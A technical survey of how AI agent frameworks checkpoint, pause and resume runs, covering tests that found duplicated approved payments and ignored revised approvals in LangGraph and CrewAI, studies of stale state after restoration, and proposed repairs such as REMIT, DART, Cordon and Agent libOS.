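The rules differ mainly in how much work counts as one unit. For example, a developer might write a single step that reserves €18,400 in the company's treasury system and then waits for the manager. If the framework reruns the whole step on resumption, it makes the reservation twice. Putting the reservation and the wait in separate steps can prevent this.

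LlamaIndex is the most explicit about repetition. By default, it saves no checkpoints automatically, so the application has to save the state itself, for instance whenever a step finishes. *Writing durable workflows* describes a run that processes 100 items, eight at a time, and fails after 60. The restored run keeps the 60 results but may repeat up to eight items that were under way. LlamaIndex calls this wasted computing rather than wrong output, which is true if the step only looks things up, but if each item were a payment, up to eight payments could be made twice.

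### The resume contract

Khan set out what a developer should be able to rely on when resuming a run. The resulting "resume contract" has six properties.

| Property | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from its latest saved state, not from its starting values |
| Effect exactly-once | An external effect happens no more than once, however often the run pauses or crashes |
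| Fork determinism | If somebody deliberately answers the same question again on a new branch, that branch follows the new answer |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save data that breaks the developer's declared format |
| Consume-once | One approval works once, and a repeated copy of it does nothing |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from identical records skip and repeat the same steps |

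A framework that refused every request to resume would satisfy all six, so Khan added the requirement that a run must eventually finish.

Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. Suppose the manager's "yes" reaches the framework twice. If a network error caused the second copy, the framework should ignore it. If someone sent it on purpose to start a second branch, the framework should run the approved action again there. When the second copy looks the same in both cases, no program can handle both correctly. Even a program that guesses at random will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Khan therefore also requires the interface to let a caller mark a message as a deliberate fork.

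To check that the six properties can hold together, Khan wrote a small model of a workflow in TLA+, a language for describing systems precisely, and ran a program that explores every state the model can reach. The model had 59 states with three tasks, one of which needed approval, and a larger version with ten tasks and up to four crashes had 7.4 million. Neither had any violations. A separate computer-checked proof covers workflows of any size.

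Khan then added faults to the model one at a time. When recovery always restarted at the first task, the program found a violation after four states. The workflow ran task 1, saved the result, crashed and ran task 1 again. This fault broke three of the six properties. The model shows that the contract is consistent and that common faults violate it, but testing is needed to find out whether real frameworks have these faults.

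### Testing five frameworks

In July 2026 Khan tested the then-current versions of five frameworks. The main tests used plain Python functions instead of agents, so the results did not depend on a language model's output. A counter recorded each function action that stood for an external effect, and many tests also kept a ledger outside the framework's own records. To make the crashes repeatable, Khan triggered them at specific events, for example by killing a process immediately after it had saved a result.

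| Framework | Finished work after a crash or restoration | A different answer to the same approval | Invalid data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Ran again after a crash, not after an approval | Ignored | Saved without an error |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Ran again | Not tested | Not tested |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Ran again only with `wait_for_event`, as documented | Followed | Rejected |
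| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Did not run again, because the run could not resume | Not tested | Rejected |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Did not run again | Not tested | Rejected |

These results apply to the particular versions and documented ways of pausing and recovering that Khan tested. Frameworks change quickly, and LangChain's documentation already covers a feature that needs LangGraph 1.2.12. Khan also does not estimate how often users encounter these faults. A fault that appears in ten out of ten test runs may still be rare in practice if the conditions for it seldom arise.

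LangGraph repeated a finished task after a crash even when it had saved the task's result. In one series of tests, a workflow of two tasks wrote to the database five times, and Khan killed the process after each write in turn. Finished work ran again in all four cases where the workflow was incomplete. This contradicts the statement in LangChain's documentation that successful nodes do not run again. The results were the same with all three storage systems tested.

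A crash during the wait did no harm. Khan killed processes that were waiting for an approval in each of the three frameworks that can pause a run this way. Each time, the approval request was still saved, and the approved action happened once after the answer. The payment agent would therefore probably get through a server restart over the weekend. The risk comes on Monday morning, when the agent starts to act on the approval.

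CrewAI's repetition was harder to spot. Khan's test had two functions. The first added 1 to a counter and the second added 10, so the correct total was 11. CrewAI saved a checkpoint after the first function finished, and then the second failed. On restoration, CrewAI reset the counter to its starting value and ran the first function again, so the total still came to 11. Only Khan's separate count of effects showed that the first function had run twice. If that function had charged a customer's card, the customer would have been charged twice while CrewAI's own records looked correct.

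This test used a flow, and its result contradicts CrewAI's statement in earlier documentation that crews, flows and agents could all "resume without re-running completed work". Khan has not yet tested whether crews, which need live agents, skip their completed tasks.

In pydantic-graph, a crash in the middle of a node left a file that the framework would not load, so the run did not resume and no work was repeated. Versions 2.0 and later no longer save runs this way.

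LangGraph can save invalid data that causes errors later. In Khan's test, a function put an empty value into a list meant to contain only text, and LangGraph saved it without raising an error. When this happened in the middle of a workflow, an error appeared one step later, and after that LangGraph could no longer read the thread's history.

### A second answer that LangGraph saved and ignored

To test forking, Khan let a workflow stop for approval, answered "yes", and then went back to the same checkpoint and answered "no". LangGraph followed the "yes" both times. The "no" was in the database, but LangGraph used the earlier answer attached to that checkpoint. This rule is useful because it makes a repeated "yes" give the same result as the original, but it also prevents a user from changing their answer.

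The fault appeared in all five LangGraph versions that Khan tried, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9, and another user had already reported it. It also appeared in all 80 runs with live agents, 40 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 40 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In these runs, the second answer was an edited decision, but the agent repeated the tool call with the old value. For example, if a manager approved a payment of €18,400, then went back and corrected it to €14,800, the agent could pay €18,400 twice.

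### One approval, sixteen payments

LangGraph ignores a second copy of an approval if it arrives after the run has finished. But several copies can also arrive at nearly the same moment, for example when a manager clicks a button twice and a website sends the clicks to different servers. Khan simulated this by having several processes answer one waiting approval through a shared database.

With two processes, the approved action happened twice in every run, and with 16 processes and simultaneous answers it happened 16 times. Khan ran 400 tests, varying the number of processes, the type of database, and the spacing of the answers (up to 25 milliseconds). The action should have happened 400 times, but it happened 2,628 times out of a possible 2,640.

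This happens because LangGraph records an approval as used only after the step containing the approved node finishes. If another process loads the run before then, the approval still appears unused. The danger therefore lasts about as long as the node takes to run. Khan showed this by slowing the node and staggering the answers of four processes.

| Time the node takes | Answers at the same moment | Spread over 0.5 seconds | Spread over 1 second | Spread over 3 seconds |
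|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 100% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| 0.5 seconds | 100% | 100% | 78% | 38% |
| 2 seconds | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The percentages are the average share of processes that carried out the action. With four processes, the correct figure is 25 per cent. A node that waits for a model's response or a bank's reply can easily take several seconds, so deployed agents may be exposed for longer than in Khan's fastest tests.

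Both processes still carried out the action when they ran on separate machines. With one next to the database, the other on a slow connection, and a node that took five seconds, this happened in all ten runs. In an earlier attempt the node took only two seconds, so the distant process always arrived too late, and LangGraph correctly ignored it.

### The REMIT repair

Khan also wrote REMIT, a software package that sits between LangGraph and its checkpoint database and corrects three of the faults.

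- It checks data against the declared format before LangGraph saves it, and raises an error if the data is invalid.
- When an application deliberately returns to an older checkpoint, REMIT hides the earlier answer, so LangGraph uses the new one.
- When a process loads a run that is waiting for approval, REMIT enters a claim in the shared database. The database accepts one claim per approval, and any other process gets an error before the approved node runs.

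The third repair is optional. With it switched on, the action happened once per run in ten runs on both types of database and in ten runs with processes on two machines.

Khan's early attempts at the second and third repairs failed because they acted when LangGraph wrote to the database. LangGraph loads the saved state, decides what to do, and only then passes its decision to the storage layer. In the failed version of the third repair, the losing process received an error only after it had carried out the action. Khan solved the problem by making both repairs act when LangGraph loads the saved state.

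If a run claims an approval at loading, an operator who opens a waiting payment only to inspect it uses up the claim, because LangGraph loads a run the same way whether somebody wants to continue it or just look at it. REMIT provides a setting that marks a request as inspection only, but existing tools do not use it, so Khan left the third repair off by default.

REMIT adds little delay, with running times within 5 per cent of LangGraph's. Khan also ran the same kind of workflow on DBOS, a durable execution engine. DBOS passed every test Khan gave it but took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph's usual method to continue after an answer.

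LangGraph can repeat finished work after a crash, and Khan does not list this fault among those repaired. REMIT's tested connection is to LangGraph, so it does not yet help CrewAI users. Khan has computer-checked proofs for the central decision functions but not for the complete package. The optional claim covers processes that share one database, and Khan has not tested it when the network between them fails.

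REMIT also cannot determine whether a bank received a payment if the connection broke before the reply arrived, so the agent still needs an idempotency key.

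## When restored state no longer fits the world

Khan found gaps between frameworks' promised and actual behavior. Even without such gaps, resuming an agent can cause problems, because no checkpoint covers everything the agent relies on. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues examine what can still go wrong, assuming that the restoring software works as documented and that nobody has altered the checkpoint.

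### What comes together in a restored agent

Wu and colleagues treat an agent as several separate parts, such as the framework's record of the task, the files in the sandbox and the programs running there. Each part changes as the agent works. A checkpoint made at time t₁ copies some of these parts and leaves out the rest. If an operator restores it at a later time t₂, the resumed agent combines three kinds of state:

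- The parts in the checkpoint go back to how they were at t₁.
- The parts outside the checkpoint stay as they are. A part that kept running is now newer than the checkpoint, while one that crashed and restarted may be older, or empty.
- The outside world is in its state at t₂.

Suppose the framework saves only the conversation, and the operator restores the payment agent's Friday checkpoint at noon on Monday. The conversation goes back to Friday evening, but the payment instruction in the sandbox and the bank's records stay as they were on Monday. Each of the three is genuine, but they may never have existed at the same time.

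Wu and colleagues consider a recovery safe only if the agent could properly have reached the combination of its restored state and the current state of the world, and its next step is legitimate from there. Repeating a payment that has already gone through breaks this rule.

### Five failures

An agent can lose part of its own state. Imagine that the payment agent checks its payment file on Friday and notes in the conversation that the file is correct. The sandbox crashes, and the replacement comes with a standard set of files that includes last month's payments. The framework restores the conversation, including the note, and the agent submits last month's file as if it had checked it. Wu and colleagues call this incomplete coverage, because the checkpoint left out something the agent needed.

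Saving more parts does not help if the copies come from different moments. Suppose the agent corrects a wrong account number in the file and confirms the correction. If the operator restores the conversation from after the correction and the file from before it, the conversation will include a correction that is missing from the file. In Chandy and Lamport's terms, the two copies do not form a consistent cut.

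An exact copy of the saved state can also be misleading if the outside world has changed. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that has a list of current employees who may receive confidential documents. If someone leaves the company after the checkpoint and the operator then restores the old list, the agent sends the next document to a former employee.

Repeating a step after a restore can produce a different outcome. An agent that checks ten random invoices from a large batch might find a forged one and crash before recording it. After the restore, it picks ten others, finds nothing wrong and approves the batch. Neither check was faulty, but the rollback replaced a result that would have stopped the batch with one that let it through. Anyone who can trigger rollbacks could repeat them until the agent gives the answer they want. If the agent obtained approval for one plan and the repeated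 step produces another, the approval can also carry over to the wrong action.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's results depend on chance. They collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, ten for each task in each set-up. Two runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of their text, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model always choose the most likely next word. One agent solved 34.4 per cent of the tasks on a single attempt. It solved 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 per cent all five times. For about 37 per cent of tasks, five attempts would therefore include both a success and a failure. These runs started from the beginning of a task, so an agent restored near the end would have less room to diverge.

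The last failure is losing the record of an external effect. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent requests a new access key from a cloud service and crashes before it records the key's identifier. After it is restored, it requests and receives a second key. It manages the second key properly, but the first key still works and nobody is tracking it.

### Restoring 1,735 agent runs

Wu and colleagues measured how often these failures occur. They used 241 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, whose tasks involve a Linux command line, a database and a simulated household. An agent based on the DeepSeek-v4 model attempted each of the 347 tasks in LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B, for a total of 1,735 executions.

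After an execution finished, the researchers picked one of its checkpoints at random, restored it with the framework's recovery function and reran the relevant later steps. AI agents did most of the analysis. They traced which steps depended on which state, applied a rule for each of the five failures, and confirmed the suspected cases by rolling back. The researchers also labelled every case by hand, and their labels matched the automatic verdicts 99.5 per cent of the time.

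| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 1,166 (67%) |
| Parts saved at different moments | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 489 (28%) |
| Changed outside world | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 198 (11%) |
| Different outcome on repetition | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 1,174 (68%) |
| Lost record of an external effect | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 40 (2%) |

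Each framework had 347 executions, and one execution can appear in several rows.

E2B had no cases of missing or mismatched internal state, because its snapshot copies the sandbox's files and memory together. LangGraph and CrewAI save their own records but not the files, so most of their restored agents lacked something they needed. Hermes and Cline do save files, which reduced the amount of missing state, but both can return the files to one point in the task and the conversation to another. These two systems produced all 489 cases of mismatched parts. Adding files to a checkpoint is therefore only a partial improvement unless the system restores the files and the conversation to the same point.

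A whole-machine snapshot helped much less with the other failures. Half of E2B's executions still had a different outcome when the researchers repeated the later steps, and 55 encountered changes outside the sandbox. A larger snapshot can't prevent either problem, because the sandbox's memory doesn't contain the model's next output or the bank's records.

Wu and colleagues attribute CrewAI's zero for a changed outside world to its checkpoints, which came from the start of the task, before the agent had learned anything about the world that could go out of date. The zero is therefore not strong evidence that CrewAI handles such changes safely. They also warn against using the table to rank the frameworks by security, because each one saves checkpoints at different times. For E2B, the researchers took the snapshots themselves, one after every completed tool call.

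The two largest totals depend on how Wu and colleagues defined and tested for failures. They counted only "security-relevant" failures, but applied the term to any state or output that could make the task fail or change its result. A missing program that causes a software test to fail would qualify. The 67 per cent for missing state therefore means that restoring a random checkpoint often breaks something the task depends on, not that two-thirds of restorations would let somebody steal money. When the researchers looked for different outcomes, they repeated the later steps three times, so each execution had three chances to diverge. Some of the failures are still exploitable, since Wu and colleagues built working attacks from all 30 findings they sampled.

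The smallest total, 2 per cent for lost records, has the opposite problem. Most of the tasks took place entirely on the test machine, and the agents rarely made a payment, sent a message or made any other lasting change to an outside service. That kept the figure low, so it cannot be used to estimate the risk for an agent whose job is to pay invoices.

### Acting first or recording first

Wu and colleagues therefore built 96 small workflows that each performed one external action. They made two versions of each, one that performed the action before recording it as done and one that recorded it first. They caused a failure between the two steps, resumed from the latest checkpoint and checked whether the action had happened exactly once.

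| Type of action | Workflows | Failures when acting first | Failures when recording first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

The output commit problem recurs when an agent is interrupted between making a payment and recording it. If the agent pays first, the checkpoint has no record of the payment, so the resumed agent pays again. If it records first, the checkpoint marks the payment as done, so the resumed agent never makes it.

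The researchers placed the interruption in the most dangerous gap every time, so these failure rates don't estimate how often a deployed agent would go wrong. If a server crashes at random once in 1,000 hours and the gap lasts half a second, a crash would fall in the gap about once in 7.2 million payments, which a company could tolerate.

But interruptions are not spread at random, because contacting a bank is itself a common cause of trouble. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment request whose response is lost. The gap can also be much longer than half a second. If a framework saves only at the end of a step, and the step sends a payment and then waits for a receipt, the saved state has no record of the payment until the receipt arrives.

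Developers can still choose which error they would rather have. Recording a payment before making it might suit the payment agent, because a supplier who has not been paid will usually complain, whereas one who has been paid twice may not. A safety warning might be better sent before it is recorded, because sending it twice does little harm and failing to send it could do a lot.

### When the agent has only been waiting

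Every restoration in the main study was a rollback, because the researchers let each task finish and then went back to an earlier point. Most agents that wait for approval need something simpler, which could be called a clean pause. The system quiesces the agent, saves all its state, and later resumes one copy from the latest save. This is the closest equivalent to a swap under TSO.

The direct evidence on whether agents repeat actions after a clean pause is encouraging. Khan ran live agents in LangGraph that stopped for approval before using a tool, with 40 runs each on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the 80 runs repeated the approved action, though with only 40 runs per model, the true failure rate for either model could still be up to about 9 per cent. In a separate test without a language model, a workflow with two approvals also performed each action once, even though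 Khan restarted the session between the approvals.

These tests changed nothing in the outside world while the agent waited. In Zhang and colleagues' example of why such changes matter, a company approves an invoice for payment and then puts the supplier on a list of firms it must not pay. The agent and the request are the same as before, but the approval no longer reflects what the company wants.

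Agents often keep using outdated information even without a pause. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) gave three models 40 questions to answer from a set of files. In each task, the agent read a file containing a false fact, and the researchers immediately corrected the file without telling it. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of the 40 questions correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 24. All three got every question right when the files were correct from the start.

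In another version, Liu and colleagues added a short alert that the file had changed, but the scores rose only to 26, 23 and 31. The agents had a tool for rereading the file, but many did not use it, or at least not well enough to correct the answer. The researchers designed the tasks to produce this error, so the scores do not measure how common it is in everyday work. They do suggest that an alert alone is a weak safeguard.

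### Knowing the date and ignoring it

An agent that returns from a long pause may not even use the date well. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested assistants whose saved conversations included an appointment and notes on how to prepare for it. The user came back 30 or 120 days after the appointment date and asked how to plan the evening. The saved conversations had not changed and did not show whether the user had attended.

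Four of the five models nearly always checked the clock. The judges could classify 92 of the answers given after a clock check, and 42 of these still treated the appointment as upcoming. Su and colleagues examined 346 answers for which they could read the model's reasoning, and 342 of these mentioned that the date had passed. In 116 of them, the model still told the user to prepare.

How the software presented the date made a large difference. The researchers compared answers to the same cases with and without extra information.

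| Information given to the model | Matched cases | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current date in the user's message | 118 | 71 | 28 |
| Result of a clock check, already in the conversation | 124 | 73 | 32 |
| A statement that the appointment date has passed | 123 | 73 | 0 |

When the software supplied a clock reading, the models made the error more often after a longer absence. They made it in 18 of 93 cases after 30 days and in 30 of the same 93 after 120 days.

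The statement that removed the error also encouraged a different one, which was to assume that the user had kept the appointment when they might have missed it. Of 189 answers given with that statement, 102 contained words associated with having kept the appointment. This count came from a simple word search that also picked up cautious phrasing, so there were probably fewer real mistakes. The payment agent could make a similar mistake if it learned that an invoice's due date had passed and assumed that somebody had paid it.

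Results varied widely between models. After checking the clock, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the original error in 20 of 24 answers and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 21, so the weakness may be fading as models improve. The test also used invented conversations in Chinese about matters such as health checks and visa interviews, and another model judged the answers. Even so, the results are a good reason to doubt that adding Monday's date to the payment agent's conversation would be enough.

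The wording of a saved conversation can also mislead an agent after it resumes. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in their agents' records whose meaning depended on the circumstances, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If the payment agent writes on Friday that the supplier's account is "currently" valid, the sentence looks just as current on Monday. "Valid at 17:20 on Friday" would avoid this problem, and Wu and colleagues recommend writing saved information in this definite form.

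Checking again after the pause shortens the period in which something can change, but does not eliminate it. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer screen. One agent succeeded 96 per cent of the time when its chance to act remained open until it responded, but only 29 per cent of the time when that chance could disappear while it was still working out what to do. Bank details change much more slowly than notifications on a screen, but an agent that looks up an account at 8:30 and spends ten minutes on other checks before paying is still using ten-minute-old information.

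### What remains after a clean pause

A clean pause removes some of the five failures, and a longer wait makes others worse. The following comparison is an inference from Wu and colleagues' definitions, not a result they measured.

| Failure | After a clean pause | If the pause is longer | After a rollback or fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | Possible, if the save omits something the agent needs | More likely | Possible |
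| Parts saved at different moments | Avoided, if all parts go back together | No change | Likely if only some parts go back |
| Changed outside world | Possible | More likely | Possible, and certain if the agent itself has changed something since the save |
| Different outcome on repetition | Avoided, if the framework repeats nothing | No change | Likely |
| Lost record of an external effect | Avoided | No change | Likely if the agent has acted since the save |

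Quiescing prevents mismatches between the saved parts. If the payment agent has stopped completely on Friday evening, the system can copy the conversation a minute before the payment file, because neither changes in that minute. Quiescing also means that the agent has finished and recorded every external action before the save, so the restored agent has a record of them all.

Missing state can still cause trouble, and the risk grows the longer an agent is paused. A sandbox that survives for an hour may be gone after a weekend. The software around the agent can change as well. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to pausing agents built with the company's software kit, advises developers to store a version marker with the saved state if an approval may take a while, because the models, prompts or tools may change. Suppose the saved request is to pay a supplier €18,400, stored as the number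 18,400, and over the weekend a developer changes the payment tool to take amounts in cents. When the agent resumed on Monday, it would pay the supplier €184 instead of €18,400.

The risk from a changed outside world grows more predictably. Suppose a payment depends on k facts that change independently, each at an average rate of r times a year. The chance that at least one changes during a pause of t years is

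1 − e^(−krt).

If a paused payment depends on five facts that each change once a year on average, the chance that at least one is outdated is 0.06 per cent after an hour, 3.5 per cent after a 63-hour weekend and 34 per cent after 30 days. The rates are made up, but they show why a long wait can require a precaution that seems unnecessary for a short one. A company that paused 1,000 such payments every weekend would have about 35 with an outdated fact each time.

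The manager's approval does not solve this problem, because on Monday the manager sees the summary the agent wrote on Friday, with Friday's account number. If the supplier has since closed that account, the manager is relying on outdated information.

Even in an ordinary resumption, LangGraph restarts the waiting node from the beginning, which is in effect a small rollback. If the model writes the payment instruction at the start of the node, it writes the instruction again after the manager answers. The new version may name a different account or amount, and the manager's "yes" would then apply to an instruction the manager never saw.

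### What rollback and forking add

A rollback can leave an agent with old information even after a very short interruption. If the payment agent crashes on Monday morning just after paying the supplier, and an operator restores the Friday checkpoint two minutes later, the agent's information is 63 hours old. The bank's records have also changed since the checkpoint, because the agent changed them itself. An agent resuming from a clean pause has to discover only what other people and systems changed, but after a rollback it also has to discover its own forgotten work.

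It can still be worth accepting the risks of a rollback to get rid of bad work. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that saves an approved version of a document, then saves an experimental change that fails a required check. Afterwards, a tool call fails. Resuming from the latest save would keep the faulty change, so the approved version is the better starting point if its approval still applies. The risks of rolling back are small if the agent has changed only the document, and much larger if it has also emailed the new version to a customer.

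A fork can cause trouble even when the checkpoint is up to date. If two copies of the payment agent start from the latest save on Monday, both have correct information until one pays the invoice. The other copy's information is then wrong, because it has no record of that payment, just as it would have no record of one a colleague made over the weekend. This can happen even when the copies share a processor. Khan repeated the LangGraph test of simultaneous answers on a small cloud machine with a single processor, where the copies had to take turns. The approved action should have happened 320 times but happened 1,342 times.

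An idempotency key protects against repeated payments, but the protection can expire before somebody resumes the agent. Suppose a similar agent with permission to pay without approval sends a payment on Friday evening, crashes before recording it and stays down until Monday. According to Stripe's documentation page *Idempotent requests*, the older version of its interface can delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old. Retrying on Friday night would be harmless, but by Monday Stripe may have deleted the key. It would then treat a retry with the same key as a new request and could pay the supplier again.

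Until the key expires, Stripe compares any request that reuses it with the original and returns an error if the details differ. This check does not help if the restored agent also creates a new key. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that restored agents get past duplicate checks because their requests differ from the originals.

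## Methods for making restoration safe

A restored agent can pay twice even when the bank checks for duplicates. *ACRFence*, from March 2026, gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 under a randomly generated reference. Another service then sends a malformed reply, the agent crashes, and the framework restores a checkpoint from just before the transfer. The restored conversation has no record of the payment, so the agent sends the $500 again with a new reference, and the bank's check misses the duplicate.

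The same work reports a test of this accident with Claude Code, the open model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restoration and in none of the ten runs without one. The restorations almost certainly caused the duplicate payments, though with only ten runs, the true rate of duplicates after a restoration could be as low as about 69 per cent. The work also includes a survey of 12 agent frameworks, all of which had reports of repeated tool calls or related faults.

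### Replay or fork

The proposed repair is a program between the agent and its tools that logs every irreversible call, such as the payment agent's transfer of €18,400, along with its arguments and the branch of the conversation it came from. After a restoration, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally vary, such as references and times, and compare those that show the call's purpose, such as the amount and the recipient.

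| What the restored agent tries | What the program would do |
|---|---|
| Pay the same supplier the same amount, with a new reference | Return the bank's original reply without contacting the bank (a replay) |
| Pay a different supplier | Block the call, show the logged payment, and require somebody to start an explicit fork |
| Use a single-use approval again | Tell the agent, before it tries, that the approval is spent |

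The last row matters because restoring a checkpoint can bring back an approval that the agent has already used. In a small test, a service that checked only the approval's digital signature accepted it again both times, while a service that kept a list of used approvals refused it.

The paper tests only the fault. Nobody had built the program meant to repair it, so the program's error rate is unknown. The model making the comparison would have to distinguish a repeated payment from a genuine second one, for example when a supplier sends two monthly invoices for the same amount. If it mistook the second payment for a repeat, the agent would receive the first payment's receipt and the second invoice would go unpaid. The program would also have no reply to return if the agent had crashed before the bank answered.

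### Finished work that depends on the restored step

Rolling back one part of a task can also invalidate other parts that have already finished. *DART* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) describes a scheduling assistant with two subtasks. One reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and the other picks a time and sends the invitations. After the invitations have gone out, the runtime finds that the calendar data was out of date. It can restore the first subtask and run it again, but the new list may not include the time in the invitations.

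DART, which dates from May 2026, checks for such conflicts before it restores anything.

1. It identifies exactly which run of which subtask failed, since a task may run the same subtask several times, for instance once per invoice.
2. It looks through the checkpoints belonging to that run. DART saves one when a subtask starts and others at points that developers have reviewed in advance.
3. It rejects a checkpoint if later, finished work has used the subtask's output, or if the developers have marked an effect since then as one that a rollback must not cross.
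4. It restores the latest checkpoint that passes. If none does, it runs the whole task again.

In an audit of 47 attempted recoveries, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12. Yang and colleagues judged that none of the allowed recoveries were unsafe and none of the blocks were mistakes. In one scheduling test where later work was already final, restoring a LangGraph checkpoint failed every time. DART succeeded after repeating one step, while starting over required repeating a median of 25.5 steps.

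The fallback in step 4, rerunning the whole task, can repeat the task's external effects. Rerunning the scheduling task would send everybody a second invitation, and rerunning the payment agent's task could pay the supplier again. Yang and colleagues describe the fallback as always safe, and it worked in their tests, but DART would need something like the replay rule above to make it safe for tasks with external effects. DART also responds only to failures the runtime can detect, such as a tool error or a timeout, so out-of-date calendar data that nobody notices would not trigger a recovery.

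*Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026), released in the same month, focuses on the record of an agent's run. It stores each run as a durable trace that people can inspect, and keeps the files the run produced. Its project page describes it as early alpha software whose interfaces may still change.

### Holding external effects back

Another way to make rollback safe is to let nothing leave the system until the task is finished. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a runtime that does this. While the agent works, its file changes go into a private copy of the workspace, and its messages and other outside requests wait in an outbox. When the task ends, Cordon checks all of these together, then either applies the file changes and releases the requests or discards everything. This extends the output commit rule, which holds back an output until the system can recover the state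 behind it. Cordon also checks whether the output is allowed.

Cordon applies the instructions, permissions and company policy in force when it makes this final check, not those in force when the agent started. If a company's policy includes a list of blocked suppliers and the company adds a supplier over the weekend, Cordon can stop Monday's payment to that supplier. It would not detect that the supplier had closed its bank account, because the policy would not contain that fact. Cordon also limits each approval to one action, one recipient and a set period.

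Each request in the outbox has its own idempotency key. After a crash, Cordon can send the stored request with its stored key, so the model has no chance to write a new reference. How Cordon recovers depends on how far the task had got.

| Stage at the crash | What Cordon does on restarting |
|---|---|
| Nothing has run yet | Cancels the task |
| Commands were running and the records are incomplete | Asks a person to review it |
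| The final check was under way | Repeats the check |
| The check had passed but file changes were not all in place | Finishes if the files match the saved list, and otherwise rolls back |
| A request had already left the outbox | Does not send it again without evidence that the earlier attempt failed |

Chen and colleagues designed 45 workflows to end in a harmful action, such as putting a password from a log file into a message. Cordon stopped all 45 before the action took effect, while defences modelled on existing products stopped 14. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose workflows in which the harm appears only when several steps are seen together.

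The rollback tests are more relevant to restoration. In each of 15 trials without a language model, an agent's faulty step changed files, the system rolled back the changes, and a check tested whether the task could continue. The task could continue in all 15 trials with Cordon, in 12 when Git reset the tracked files and deleted the untracked ones, and in none with Git's plain restore command, which left a median of 73 differences in the files. Cordon's rollback took a median of 4.17 milliseconds.

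An outbox works less well when the agent needs an answer before it can go on. The payment agent needs the bank's receipt before it can write the ledger entry, but the bank issues no receipt for a request still in the outbox. The developer would have to end one transaction at the payment and begin another for the ledger, so a rollback during the ledger stage would not undo the payment. Cordon also cannot hold back actions by tools it cannot interpret, so it either blocks those tools or records that they acted outside its control.

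### Permissions that stay revoked

A checkpoint may contain permissions that the company has since withdrawn. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory and state, warns that recovery can grant them again. It found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered offered any rollback mechanism.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, prevents this by storing permissions separately from anything the model reads or writes. When somebody forks an agent from a checkpoint, the new copy receives only

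A_fork = A_saved ∩ A_current ∩ M,

where A_saved is the set of permissions in the checkpoint, A_current is the set the original agent holds now, and M is the limit set for the task, if there is one. The symbol ∩ means that a permission has to be in every set.

For example, on Friday the payment agent has permission to pay suppliers and edit their records. On Saturday an administrator revokes its permission to edit records and gives it permission to read tax files. If somebody forks Friday's checkpoint on Monday, the copy can only pay suppliers. It cannot edit records because the administrator revoked that permission, and it cannot read tax files because the checkpoint did not include that permission. The administrator has to grant permission again before the copy can read the tax files.

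Agent libOS, which dates from June 2026, also handles crashes that occur between performing an action and recording it. It records the intended action before contacting an outside service, and records the outcome once the service responds. If it crashes between these two steps, it marks the outcome as unknown. On restarting, it can request a receipt from the service if the service supports this. Otherwise it flags the action for attention and does not repeat it.

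Agent libOS records only an intention, so its record remains true whether or not the payment went through. The record-first workflows that Wu and colleagues tested instead marked the action as done.

In its main evaluation, Agent libOS completed all 33 tasks, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongly refused actions in 119 checks for each. All 12 runs of a workflow test with a live model were safe. These results cover only actions that pass through the runtime. Zhang notes that an administrator with direct access to the database could alter the records, and that the system cannot undo irreversible effects.

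### The laptop purchase, step by step

Some rules apply to combinations of actions. For example, a school may be willing to pay either of two suppliers for a laptop, but not both. In August 2026, Zheng and colleagues devised a method that checks such rules before a fork, a restoration or a merge (which brings separate branches of a task back together) takes effect.

In their laptop example, the school's policy allows two complete sequences:

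- reserve the budget, approve one purchase, pay supplier L, ship the laptop
- reserve the budget, approve one purchase, pay supplier R, ship the laptop

The runtime logs each authorisation in a place the agent cannot change.

| Step | Authorisations in the log afterwards |
|---|---|
| The agent reserves the budget | Budget |
| It saves a checkpoint | Budget |
| The school approves one purchase | Budget, approval |
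| The agent forks the task to consider both suppliers | Budget, approval |
| It authorises payment to R | Budget, approval, payment to R |
| It asks to restore the checkpoint and consider L | Budget, approval, payment to R |

The checker accepts the fork because the agent can still finish the purchase with either supplier. If the policy had barred supplier R, the checker would have rejected the fork rather than silently continue with L alone. The agent had asked to keep both options open, and only the school can give up an option that the task still requires.

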